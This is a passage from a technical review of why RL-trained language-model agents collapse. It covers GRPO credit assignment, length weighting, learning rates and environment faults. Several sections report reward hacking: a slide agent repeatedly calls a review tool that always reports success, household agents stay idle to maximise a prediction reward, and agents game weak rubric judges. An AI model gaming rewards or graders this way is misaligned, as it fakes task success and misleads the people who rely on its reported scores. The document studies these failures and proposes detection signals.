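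The penalty may also work for a broader reason than the one Deng and colleagues give. They split each batch of 512 into two mini-batches of 256. If the software uses each rollout once, π_old and π_now are identical during the first update, so the penalty is zero. It can act only in the second update, where it counteracts the first update's damage to rollouts for other questions. It therefore limits how far each update can disturb successful behaviour in general, rather than directly stopping a failed rollout from weakening a successful one for the same question. That limit could also reduce the harm from software disagreement, since the two programs differ most on improbable tokens.

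Wu and colleagues tested the penalty independently. It prevented collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent and a 3-billion-parameter Llama agent, but did not produce a usable checkpoint for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. With ordinary GRPO, the three agents collapsed at step 58 of 205, step 40 of 205 and step 292 of 410, respectively. *SimpleTIR*'s filter for void turns delayed these collapses by only 7 to 18 steps.

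CalibAdv, the method the paper proposes, changes the advantages. If two of the three documents from a penalised search also appear in successful rollouts, the search receives only a third of its penalty. For the final answer, CalibAdv scales up the positive advantages until they match the negative ones in total size. It also excludes from the update the marker that opens each stretch of reasoning, because successful and failed rollouts both contain it. None of the three models collapsed with CalibAdv, and the 7-billion-parameter agent's F1 score rose from 49.2% to 56.7%.

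Wu and colleagues introduced the rescaling because negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group if every rollout counts once, but the total over tokens can be negative if failed rollouts contain more tokens.

### When tool calls receive negative credit overall

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when this happens to the tokens of tool calls. It studies maths agents that run Python code and are trained with MT-GRPO, a multi-turn version of GRPO. MT-GRPO counts each rollout once per turn when it calculates the group mean and standard deviation, so a four-turn rollout counts four times.

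Suppose a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts. Let M₊ and M₋ be the number of turns in the correct and incorrect ones, d₊ and d₋ their average number of tool-call tokens per turn, and N the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole group. The total credit for tool-call tokens is then

√(M₊M₋) / N · (d₊ − d₋)

It is negative exactly when incorrect rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most rollouts succeed.

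Retries push a group toward this condition. Suppose every call takes 100 tokens and every rollout ends with an answer-only turn. A rollout with one call averages 50 tool-call tokens per turn, and one with three calls averages 75. If the one-call rollout succeeds and the three-call rollout fails, their advantages are +1.41 and −0.71, and the credits add up to 100 × 1.41 − 300 × 0.71, or about −71.

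The result also depends on how the software weights the two rollouts. Suppose the successful one is 400 tokens long and the failed one 1,600. Averaging over all 2,000 tokens, a common choice, gives a tool credit of −0.035 per token. Averaging within each rollout first and then weighting both equally gives +0.11, because the failed rollout's length no longer gives it four times the influence.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps. Accuracy peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% that a model trained without tools reached.

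| Average over training steps | 1–200 | 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that used a tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, correct minus incorrect | −24 | −122 |

At the end of training, the agent called the tool again in the next turn 89.4% of the time after a failed first call, but 11.9% after a successful one. When a rollout with retries after a failed call ended in a wrong answer, the update penalised the retries as well as the original mistake, including any retry that had fixed the code.

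Weighting rollouts by length often changed the sign of the tool credit. With the same rollouts and advantages, the credit was negative in 80.8% of batches when averaged over tokens, but in only 8.2% when each rollout had equal weight.

These measurements do not show that negative credit caused the decline. Incorrect rollouts already had more tool-call tokens per turn in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still improving. The agent also used tools slightly more often after the peak, although negative credit should discourage tool use. This may be because the total credit is a poor guide to whether tool calls become more or less likely. If every token the policy could choose at a given position received the same negative credit, the effects would cancel on average. The policy's direction depends on which calls receive more credit than others, and this penalty falls on good and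 bad calls alike.

### Correcting the credit

The proposed fix, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), adds three parts to MT-GRPO:

- **Advantage projection.** If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, the software adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. Calls in correct rollouts still receive more credit than calls in incorrect ones.
- **Decision contrast.** The software compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered directly. It then gives more credit to the marker that opens the better option, either a tool call or an answer.
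- **Supervised replay.** The software saves calls from correct rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context.

TACA raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing any one part of TACA lowered the smaller model's average by 2.7 to 3.0 points. All the maths runs used one training seed. On WebShop, TACA raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.2%.

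The training logs also show that an agent can stop using its tools without any visible loss of reward. Over the first 100 steps with the smaller model, agents trained with ReTool, an earlier method, used Python in 1.5% of rollouts, compared with 75.8% for TACA. Training accuracy was nearly the same, at 49.2% for ReTool and 48.1% for TACA. The MT-GRPO run did not peak until step 200, so a 100-step comparison cannot show whether TACA prevents the later decline.

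### The opposite mistake with length

Giving long rollouts less weight can cause a different problem. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter agents that browse websites from screenshots. The standard multi-step GRPO loss divides each rollout's contribution by its number of steps. At the start of training, failed rollouts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so each token in a typical failure had about 40% of the weight of a token in a typical success.

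The agents drifted toward longer rollouts. They kept a written memory and added roughly one entry per step, often under a generic label like "current_step". Responses grew by about a third, and entropy fell because the additional text was mostly predictable. Bai and colleagues then replaced the step count with a constant, 10. Rollouts became shorter and the memory more stable, but success on test websites stayed essentially the same. The drift therefore wasted computing time without making the agents less capable.

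Three further experiments tested whether the division caused the problem. Doubling the maximum number of steps made the memory grow further, as expected. Telling the agent to compress its memory did not solve the problem. In failed rollouts, the agent added fewer entries per step (0.71 instead of 1.13) but rewrote existing ones more often (1.46 times instead of 1.10).

The third experiment used RAFT++, which also divides by the number of steps but learns only from successful rollouts. Its memory grew too, though less, and Bai and colleagues take this as evidence against dividing by the number of steps. But because RAFT++ never penalises failures, it cannot be penalising long ones too lightly, and the division should even make it favour short successes. Some of the growth must therefore have another cause.

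Bai and colleagues' remedy gives long rollouts more influence, but *When Credit Turns Against Tools* attributes negative tool credit to that same influence. Both can be right, because a heavier penalty on long failures discourages padding but also penalizes the useful calls inside them. Which effect matters more depends on what the failed rollouts contain, so no single length weighting will suit every agent. CalibAdv and TACA partly avoid this tradeoff by adjusting credit for particular steps or tokens.

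This setting is easy to overlook. For example, the formula in Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 paper divides each rollout's loss by its own length, but according to *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the released code averages over all tokens.

### A cliff or a slow decline?

Only likelihood displacement predicts a slow decline followed by a sudden fall. Each drop in confidence makes the next one larger, and the early drops may not show in the reward. Deng and colleagues' theory does not predict when the sudden fall will begin, and it began at very different times in Wu and colleagues' runs.

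A steady loss of confidence can also look like a sudden collapse because a rollout contains many tokens. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the agent into nonsense, about 82% of 200-token rollouts avoid it. At 1% per token, only 13% do, and at 3%, almost none do. This fits the order of events in Wu and colleagues' failed runs, where outputs first turned into mixtures of letters and symbols and later into endless repetition. Entropy rose during the first stage and fell during the second, so an engineer who saw only the low entropy at the end of the run might mistake the collapse for premature narrowing.

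Negative tool credit fits a gradual decline better. The MT-GRPO agent lost about 12 points, less than a third of its peak accuracy, over 300 steps, so it would not count as collapsed under a rule that requires a 50% drop. Failed calls lead to retries, and penalties on those retries could produce more failed calls, so the decline might accelerate, though it had not by step 500. In that run, the share of calls that ran successfully was a more useful warning than how often the agent used the tool.

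## Agents that pursued a side reward and stopped doing the task

The search agents earned reward only for correct answers, and their problems came from how training divided the credit. Developers often add smaller rewards during the task, because an agent that rarely succeeds otherwise gets little guidance. In three 2026 studies, agents learned to collect a side reward or satisfy an unreliable grader, and stopped doing the task.

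Such a collapse can be invisible on a training chart, because a faulty reward can keep rising while the agent becomes useless. An engineer who watches only the reward curve then has no reason to stop the run. By contrast, when Lin's code-writing model declined under a sound grader, its training reward fell too.

### A review tool that never failed

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model to make slide presentations. The agent had up to 35 turns and 14 tools for searching the web, writing an outline, creating slides and reviewing the deck. A quality score from 0 to 1 combined six measures, including layout, relevance and how well another language model could guess the original request from the slides alone. The reward for each tool call was the resulting change in this score, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus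 0.02 if it failed.

The review tool changed nothing and reported success whatever the state of the deck, so the agent could safely earn a reward of 0.01 per turn by calling it repeatedly. After 1,000 training steps, the agent called it in all 35 turns, made no slides and collected 0.35.

| Training steps | Average training reward | Quality score of a saved checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | |
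| 50–99 | −0.953 | |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | 0.724 (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0 (step 300) |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | |
| 500 onward | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (step 1,000) |

The checkpoint from step 200 completed 46 of 48 test presentations. It scored 0.724, compared with 0.544 for an untuned Qwen model and 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller run, based on three expert demonstrations instead of 48, also produced usable checkpoints, which scored 0.623 at step 100 and 0.689 at step 200. By step 300 of the main run, the agent made two useful calls and then spent the remaining 33 turns reviewing the deck.

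Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe the checkpoints from steps 100 to 300 as particularly valuable, even though they report a score of zero at step 300. They also initially mistook the wide spread of rewards at that point for healthy variety, but tests showed that it was behaviour left over from the original model. They did not report scores between steps 200 and 300, so the fall to zero may have taken anywhere from a few updates to nearly a hundred.

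They name three causes:

- **No KL penalty.** Nothing limited how far the policy could drift over many updates.
- **The success bonus.** It rewarded calls that carried no risk and achieved nothing.
- **Groups of two.** As in Dou's runs, a trivial difference in score counted as much as a large one.

They did not repeat the run with any of these changed, so the importance of each is unknown. Even with the bonus, reviewing was not the best strategy over a whole episode. A typical presentation from the step-200 checkpoint would earn about 0.72 for quality and roughly 0.3 in bonuses, together three times as much as 35 reviews. Reviewing was attractive because, unlike creating a slide, it could not fail.

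The training log suggests that the penalties for errors mattered more than the bonus. During training, output that the software could not parse scored −2, and a failed call scored −1. Every minimum and maximum in the log is a multiple of one sixteenth, as expected from averages of 16 scores of 0, −1 or −2. The highest is exactly zero, whereas a batch of successful reviews with the bonus would have averaged 0.01. The climb from −0.95 to about −0.1 therefore seems to come from fewer failed calls, and removing the bonus alone might not have prevented the loop.

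The loop was also hard to leave because when both attempts in a pair call the review tool, they score the same, and without a KL penalty the update leaves the model unchanged. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest penalizing calls to tools that only report information, or giving less reward for each repeated use, but they have not tested either.

### Rewarded for predicting, agents stopped exploring

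The side reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* looked much safer. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task within 50 steps earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received

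0.1 × (this step's prediction score − the previous step's)

The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, so the side reward adds up to 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first. The total therefore cannot exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

All eleven runs that kept this reward throughout and used GRPO's usual scaling collapsed. The table shows the main ALFWorld runs alongside the final score of a matching run without the prediction reward.

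| Model | Early peak | Decline begins | First score of 0% | Without prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | none | steps 15–20 | step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | step 45 | step 85 | 42.9% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | step 48 | step 65 | 45.0% |

An agent can predict well by learning how the house works or by staying where nothing changes, and these agents ended up doing the latter. The study's title refers to the old question of why a creature that tries to minimise surprise, as some theories propose, would not simply sit in a dark room.

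To see what a collapsed agent did, the study ran a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter checkpoint and a healthy model of the same size for 12 episodes each in the same test setup.

| Measure | Healthy agent | Collapsed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of states visited | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Locations per episode | 4.6 | 1.25 |
| Actions that repeated the previous one | 21% | 93% |
| Invalid actions | 17.3% | 0.5% |

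The collapsed agent solved no tasks and used every available step. An engineer who monitored only valid actions and correctly formatted predictions would have rated it above the other agent.

Both agents ran in the same working environment during the replay, so the fault lies in the trained weights. The behavioural measures are stronger evidence than the 12 failed episodes, because a healthy agent with an 18% success rate would fail all 12 about 9% of the time. In a larger test, however, the final checkpoint failed all 140 games.

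### How a tiny reward took over the update

When every attempt in a group fails, a side reward makes the scores slightly unequal. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the differences, as it did for failed Sokoban attempts.

Suppose four failed attempts earn side rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the developer makes the side reward ten times smaller, the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold and the advantages stay the same. In general, if λ is the weight of the side reward and s is an attempt's unweighted score, then

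A = (λs − λ · mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The side reward's weight cancels out when advantages are normalized. In the experiments, weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, and all three runs collapsed. The software calculated the mean and standard deviation over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values, so an unusual step could in principle get an advantage as high as 14. The largest measured values were between 5 and 9.

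Updates from failed groups push the agent towards predictability, so it explores less and succeeds less often, which produces more failed groups. Once its predictions are always right, successive scores are equal and the side reward disappears too. By then the agent never succeeds at the task, so there is no task reward to change its behaviour.

The study tested this explanation by removing one part at a time. The scores are averages of the last six evaluations of 4-billion-parameter runs.

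| Reward and update | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups discarded | 39.6% |
| No prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |

Most of these are single runs, but a 50-point difference is far larger than the noise. Removing any one of the prediction reward, the division or the all-fail groups prevented the collapse. In runs without the division, the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt performance.

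Magnified noise from the random reward badly slowed learning, but the agent could not control the noise and did not settle into a loop. A complete collapse probably requires an idle behaviour that reliably earns the side reward.

A side reward is not always harmful when every attempt in a group fails. DualSQL's 0.1 reward for a well-formed query is magnified in the same way, but once every attempt is well formed, the scores are equal and the reward stops affecting training on those groups. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* argues that the danger depends on how long a side reward keeps varying within groups, not on its size. In one run with a side reward for reported confidence, the agent soon reported high confidence every time. The differences in that reward disappeared, and the run did not collapse.

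Scaling the prediction reward separately from the task reward, as Dou's CIGPO does with its reward for reading documents, also avoided the collapse. But the two agents trained this way reached only 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for ordinary GRPO with the same seeds.

### Warning signs and what they missed

The study also tried to predict collapses with an alarm that requires three signs:

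- Entropy has declined.
- The agent's predictions are at least 95% accurate.
- Episodes last at least 95% of the allowed number of steps.

Entropy alone would have given false alarms. In one successful run, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

The alarm's thresholds came from four collapsed runs. On 14 other runs, it would have caught all three collapses, at 73, 53 and 13 steps before success dropped to 6.5% or below for good. The longest warning would have come around step 57, before a collapse at step 130. Because the lead times varied so much, an engineer could not tell from the alarm how much time was left. The alarm also went off in one of the 11 runs that did not collapse, where the agent later scored 38.6%, slightly below the 44.1% average of ordinary GRPO.

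The alarm requires a prediction score, which most agents do not have. A more general measure is the share of groups in which every attempt fails. In the run with the 73-step warning, this share started around 0.5 to 0.6, rose to 1.00 and stayed there while the success rate was zero. In healthy runs it fell to about 0.25. The study did not set an alarm threshold for this share, so it has no measured lead time.

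### The same predictions outside the reward

The agent can also learn to predict without a reward for it. In further runs, the task reward stayed the same, and an added supervised loss trained the model to reproduce the correct description of the next observation. GRPO does not compare this loss across a group of attempts, so a group of failed attempts cannot magnify it.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, three runs with this loss scored 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% on household tasks, while matching runs of ordinary GRPO scored 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%. Control runs suggest that the improvement did not come from learning to predict the environment. With the first seed, training on descriptions shuffled between steps gave 81.4%, and training on random words in the same format gave 87.1%.

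So the move helped partly because it avoided the harmful scaling, and the further gain came from the extra supervised training, regardless of its content. The study describes this as regularization, meaning the additional training keeps the policy from specialising too narrowly, but how it works is unclear. Extra passes over the ordinary data gave no clear gain and random changes to the gradient did not help, so neither explains the benefit. The benefit is also unreliable. In WebShop, the simulated shop from the *RAGEN* experiments, one run finished 3 points above ordinary GRPO and another finished 14 points below it.

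With the 8-billion-parameter model, the method itself caused collapses. Two of three runs ended at zero, and the third reached 85.0%. The alarm was not designed for these failures and could not have detected them, because the failing agent's episodes ended before the step limit. In one collapsed run, the agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36 and its entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, while every group failed. A single run with half the weight on the loss finished at 65.1%, and one with shuffled descriptions finished at 78.6%. The risky combination therefore seems to be correct descriptions at full weight, though six runs are too few to estimate how often it fails.

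### A research agent that wrote its own grading criteria

Some tasks have answers that no program can check. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search for information and write long answers. A judge model compared each answer with a rubric, a list of about ten criteria written for that question, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met.

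In one version, the agent wrote the rubrics itself after researching each question. In each round, the latest policy wrote new rubrics for the same 1,000 questions, then trained on them with GRPO in groups of four. Two or three rounds generally improved the agents. Mei and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for five rounds to find out what would go wrong. The outside score below is the average of three research and search benchmarks that were not used in the reward.

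| Round | Internal reward | Outside score | Answers scoring 0 or at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 24.9% |
| 5 | 0.19 | could not be evaluated | 76.7% |

By round 4, the agent was writing fluent but off-topic answers. Its scores on two of the three benchmarks fell by 88%. Its score on the third, ResearchQA, fell only from 72.1 to 58.3. This may be because ResearchQA also grades answers against a list of criteria, so some of the habits that satisfied the agent's own rubrics still earned points.

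The rubrics changed every round, so the internal reward has no fixed scale, and some of its rise from 0.24 to 0.66 could come from easier criteria. Grading the round-2 answers with the round-4 rubrics would show how much. The changing rubrics also make this case a weaker example of a peak followed by sudden collapse than the others. The outside scores come from the end of each round, so they do not show how quickly performance fell within round 4.

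It is also unclear whether the bad rubrics were enough on their own to cause the collapse. Mei and colleagues trained a fresh copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on only the third round's rubrics, and it did about as well as the copy trained through all three rounds. The same test with the larger model's fourth-round rubrics would show whether they make a fresh copy collapse or only a model that earlier rounds had already distorted.

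Round 5 failed during training. At step 20, the policy loss spiked, and the KL divergence peaked at 0.742, nine times the maximum in round 4. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a single, very large update. The gradient norm then fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the policy loss was exactly zero for the remaining 50 steps. The KL divergence fell back to 0.055, which could be mistaken for a recovery on a chart.

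Equal scores for all four answers to a question would explain the vanished gradient, because they make the advantages zero. This fits the paper's data better than its own explanation, that the four answers had become nearly identical. Entropy ended at 1.27, almost the same as in round 3, so the text probably still varied. With an average reward of 0.19 and 76.7% of answers at one extreme or the other, more than half of the answers in the round must have scored zero. GRPO was probably left with groups of failures again, this time without a side reward to separate them.

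The last column of the table shows reward polarization, the warning signal that Mei and colleagues propose. Their rule is to stop training when it exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's value. This rule stops the 30-billion-parameter run at round 3, one round before the outside score fell. They report that the rule also works for a 14-billion-parameter model, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. Polarization in that model rose by a factor of 2.4, from 2.6% to about 6%, which is well below the 15% minimum.

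### Reading a rising reward

The 14-billion-parameter agent also declined in round 3, by about two points on average, but its internal reward fell instead of rising. A falling reward means that the policy is getting worse at the objective it trains on, so the cause may be damaged updates, a lost training signal or a software fault. If the reward rises while outside scores fall, the updates are working and the engineer should examine the reward. Saving the checkpoint with the highest training reward then makes things worse. In the slide-writing run, it would have selected an agent that made no slides.

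The household agents fall between these patterns. Success earned 100 times the maximum reward for predictions, so the total reward must have dropped as the agents stopped succeeding, even though prediction accuracy rose to 100%. A chart of the total reward would have shown the collapse, but the prediction reward had to be plotted separately to show what the agents were pursuing. When reward rises while test scores fall, *What Broke & Why* likewise advises engineers to check each part of the reward and examine the agent's behaviour.

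Two studies by Scale AI researchers track the divergence in single answers instead of agents. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a judge's scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the first judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

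The size of the gap between the judges' scores is weak evidence by itself, since one judge may be stricter. But if that judge were always stricter by the same amount, its scores would still have risen, and they fell. These declines took hundreds of steps, so a rising reward can mask a slow decline as well as a sudden collapse.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly dropping part of each rubric at every step, so the policy could not rely on the same easy criterion each time. Dropping about half of the criteria cut the decline on science questions to 16.4 points.

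A better judge helps more, but it cannot make up for a rubric that omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a weak judge and a strong one. With the weak judge, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training reward gave no sign of the decline. With the strong judge, the benchmark score kept improving. Yet when other strong models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete by the rubric's standards, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

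Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it answer, and compare how probable that answer is with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of when the outside judges' scores peaked. This signal detects exploitation of a weak judge, but probably not a gap in the rubric, since the model sees the same incomplete rubric.

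Some aspects of quality can get worse even when the total score is rising for good reasons. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) split rubric scores into separate aspects of quality and found that some fell steadily as the total rose.

For agents with several rewards, *What Broke & Why* recommends making the side rewards depend on a correct result. In the household runs, a side reward given only after success would have been zero for every attempt in a group where all attempts failed, so GRPO would have had no differences in it to magnify. But it would also have provided no guidance on tasks the agent could not yet solve, and side rewards are usually added to provide that guidance.

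## Coding and web agents: evidence that the fault lies in the trained weights

A coding or web agent's score can drop even when the policy is sound, because each attempt also depends on a container, a tool-call parser, a grader and a model server. A fault in any of them can push the score toward zero. The most direct way to locate a fault in the weights is to run the checkpoint again in a working simulator. When researchers did this with the household agent that stayed in one room, it stayed in one room again. Most coding runs have no such replay, so the evidence has to come from logs, transcripts and changes to the training settings.

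### Ruling out the environment

The table lists the main alternatives to a damaged policy, with a test for each.

| Suspect | Test | Result if the suspect is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Count how each rollout ended | Many rollouts never reach the grader |
| Tools or their parser | Read the transcripts | The agent writes valid calls that do not run |
| Grader | Regrade saved attempts and known correct solutions | Correct work scores zero |
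| Model server | Load the checkpoint on a fresh server, and compare token probabilities with the trainer's | The score returns, or the probabilities disagree |
| Harder tasks | Score old and new checkpoints on the same tasks | Both checkpoints do equally well |

*LEGO-RL* describes two runs in which the policy was not at fault. In one, validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but task setup was failing and only 60 of 172 rollouts reached the grader. If the ungraded rollouts were scored as zero, the agent succeeded in about 43% of the graded rollouts, and the setup failures account for most of the fall. In the other run, all 1,024 rollouts ended after one turn because the parser did not match the model's tool-call format.

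Faults between the server and the trainer are harder to see. The framework records which experts the server selects for each token of a mixture-of-experts model and makes the trainer use the same ones. An early version shifted this record by one token. The correlation between the server's and the trainer's probabilities fell to 0.75, compared with 0.995 with the feature off and 0.999 with it working properly. The feature still appeared to be running normally, and only a direct comparison of the selected experts exposed the error.

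Counting environment failures does not always rule out the policy as the cause, because an agent that runs code can break its own environment. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing programs, which can exhaust the memory or crash the process that hosts it. The training system discards a rollout only when the server classifies the failure as a server fault, and the paper acknowledges that this classification can't be exact. If the server misclassifies failures that the agent caused, they disappear from the data and the policy looks healthier than it is.

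### A coding agent that stopped calling tools

The collapsed run in *LEGO-RL* trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 449 software-repair tasks. The table compares the first and last five of its 29 logged steps.

| Measure | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per rollout | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per rollout | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |
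| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| Agreement between server and trainer | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

Between steps 17 and 25, the number of turns fell from 9.0 to 1.0. In a typical late transcript, the agent wrote the shell commands it needed as code blocks in ordinary text and made no tool call. None of the commands ran, so the agent could not change the software it was supposed to repair.

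Harder training tasks cannot explain this, because held-out reward fell too, and neither can failed setups, which stayed rare. The single-turn rollouts resemble those caused by the faulty parser, but a parser that doesn't fit the model should block calls from the start. Here, the number of turns declined over many steps, and the late transcript contained no call for a parser to miss.

The server's weights are also unlikely to have been corrupted. At the end, its token probabilities still had a correlation of 0.970 with those from the trainer's copy of the weights, so that copy would probably have produced similar text.

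Together, these checks make a fault in the weights likely, but they don't rule out a fault in the agent software. If the software had stopped including the tool descriptions in the prompt, the transcripts could look much the same and the server and trainer would still agree. Running an early and a late checkpoint with the same verified prompt would settle this.

The team left open whether the disagreement between server and trainer caused the collapse or resulted from it, but the order of events suggests it was a result. The number of turns had already halved by step 17, whereas agreement first fell below 0.95 at step 21 and reached 0.851 at step 22. The agent did not recover even after agreement largely had. A smaller disagreement could still have done damage earlier, as it did in the maths runs that became stable with VeXact's matched software.

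The published figures show no rise in performance before the fall, so this isn't a clear case of a peak followed by a collapse. The loss of tool use was not very sudden either. The paper's trend statistic implies that a straight line accounts for about 89% of the variation in turns over the 29 steps. If turns had dropped abruptly once, halfway through the run, a straight line would account for at most about 75%.

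### A coding agent reduced to four-token answers

Verma describes a coding run, SW1, in which entropy fell instead of rising. The run trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public code. The agent issued commands in a sealed container and earned a reward only if the repaired program passed its tests. Over about 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the agent's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

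Verma blames the combination of a pass-or-fail reward, very few successes and symmetric clipping, which limits how much the probability of a rare good token can increase. In this account, the model could not reach the reward and began producing a short, safe output instead.

The retreat is hard to explain with GRPO alone. SW1 had no KL penalty or entropy term, so a group whose attempts all failed equally produced no gradient toward short answers or anything else. Most of the damage must have come from the rare groups that contained a success, where each success received a large advantage. The learning rate was also 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate in the main *LEGO-RL* runs.

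The next run, SW2, provides some evidence against an environment fault. It added a small KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which leaves a few influential tokens out of the update. Entropy stayed near 0.28, and the agent kept working. If the container or grader had caused the SW1 collapse, changing the update rule should not have helped. But Verma calls SW2 a bundle of fixes rather than a controlled experiment, so it is unclear which change mattered.

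A later run, SW5, collapsed again under a constant learning rate. Verma attributes this to the policy growing narrower while the updates stayed at full size, until one of them caused the collapse. The book's chapter on collapse describes about 80 stable steps and then a fall between steps 80 and 200, but its run tables put the SW5 collapse at steps 18 to 22. Given this inconsistency, neither figure is a reliable guide to when a constant rate becomes dangerous.

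SW6 used a decaying learning rate and stayed stable to step 146. It also had a lower initial rate, stronger Clip-Cov, a larger KL penalty and a limit of ten turns, so the decay may not explain the stability. SW6 also had little skill to lose, as only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test. Its average reward fell slightly, from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. *Beyond Precision* gives cleaner evidence for decay, from single-answer maths.

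### A web agent at several learning rates

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate separately in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images, on MiniWoB, a collection of small web pages with tasks such as choosing from a menu or filling in a field. The agent had already learned the tasks through supervised training. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

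The test had 11 tasks with five fixed starting conditions each, for a total of 55 episodes. The web pages behaved the same way every time, and the agent always chose its most probable token, so a change in the score between two checkpoints almost certainly came from the weights. The table gives success rates in percent for the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which read each page either as text or as a screenshot with numbered marks.

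| Learning rate | 4B, text | 8B, text | 4B, screenshots | 8B, screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.1 | 47.3 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| 0.000003 | 52.7 | up to 52.7 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.00001 | 33.3 | 36.4 (one seed) | 70.9 | 45.5 |
| 0.00002 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 38.2 |

With text input, doubling the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002 turned a partial loss of performance into a complete one, and the share of episodes with invalid output rose from 63% to 98%. With screenshots, neither model fell to zero at the same rates, so there is no universal threshold. None of the small gains at the lowest rate was statistically reliable.

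A high learning rate was not enough by itself to break the agent. With a rate of 0.00002 and a KL penalty weighted at 0.05, the trained agent got the same result as the original in all 55 episodes. Raising the rate gradually to a peak of 0.000015 and then lowering it also prevented lasting damage. That schedule roughly halves the average rate, to between the harmless 0.000005 and the harmful 0.00001, so the benefit may come from a smaller total change in the weights.

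The degraded agent scored 50.9% after one round of training and then dropped to 35–40%, while the collapsed agent never beat its starting score. Both agents lost skills they had learned in supervised training, rather than skills gained through reinforcement learning.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) found a similar dependence on the learning rate in runs that clearly improved before collapsing, though it used simulated auctions and no language model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs of one algorithm improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. At 10⁻⁷, the collapse came much earlier. At 10⁻⁹, learning was slow and no run collapsed within 500 epochs, but these policies may not have reached the level of performance at which the faster-learning ones collapsed.

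### Could the training system learn at all?

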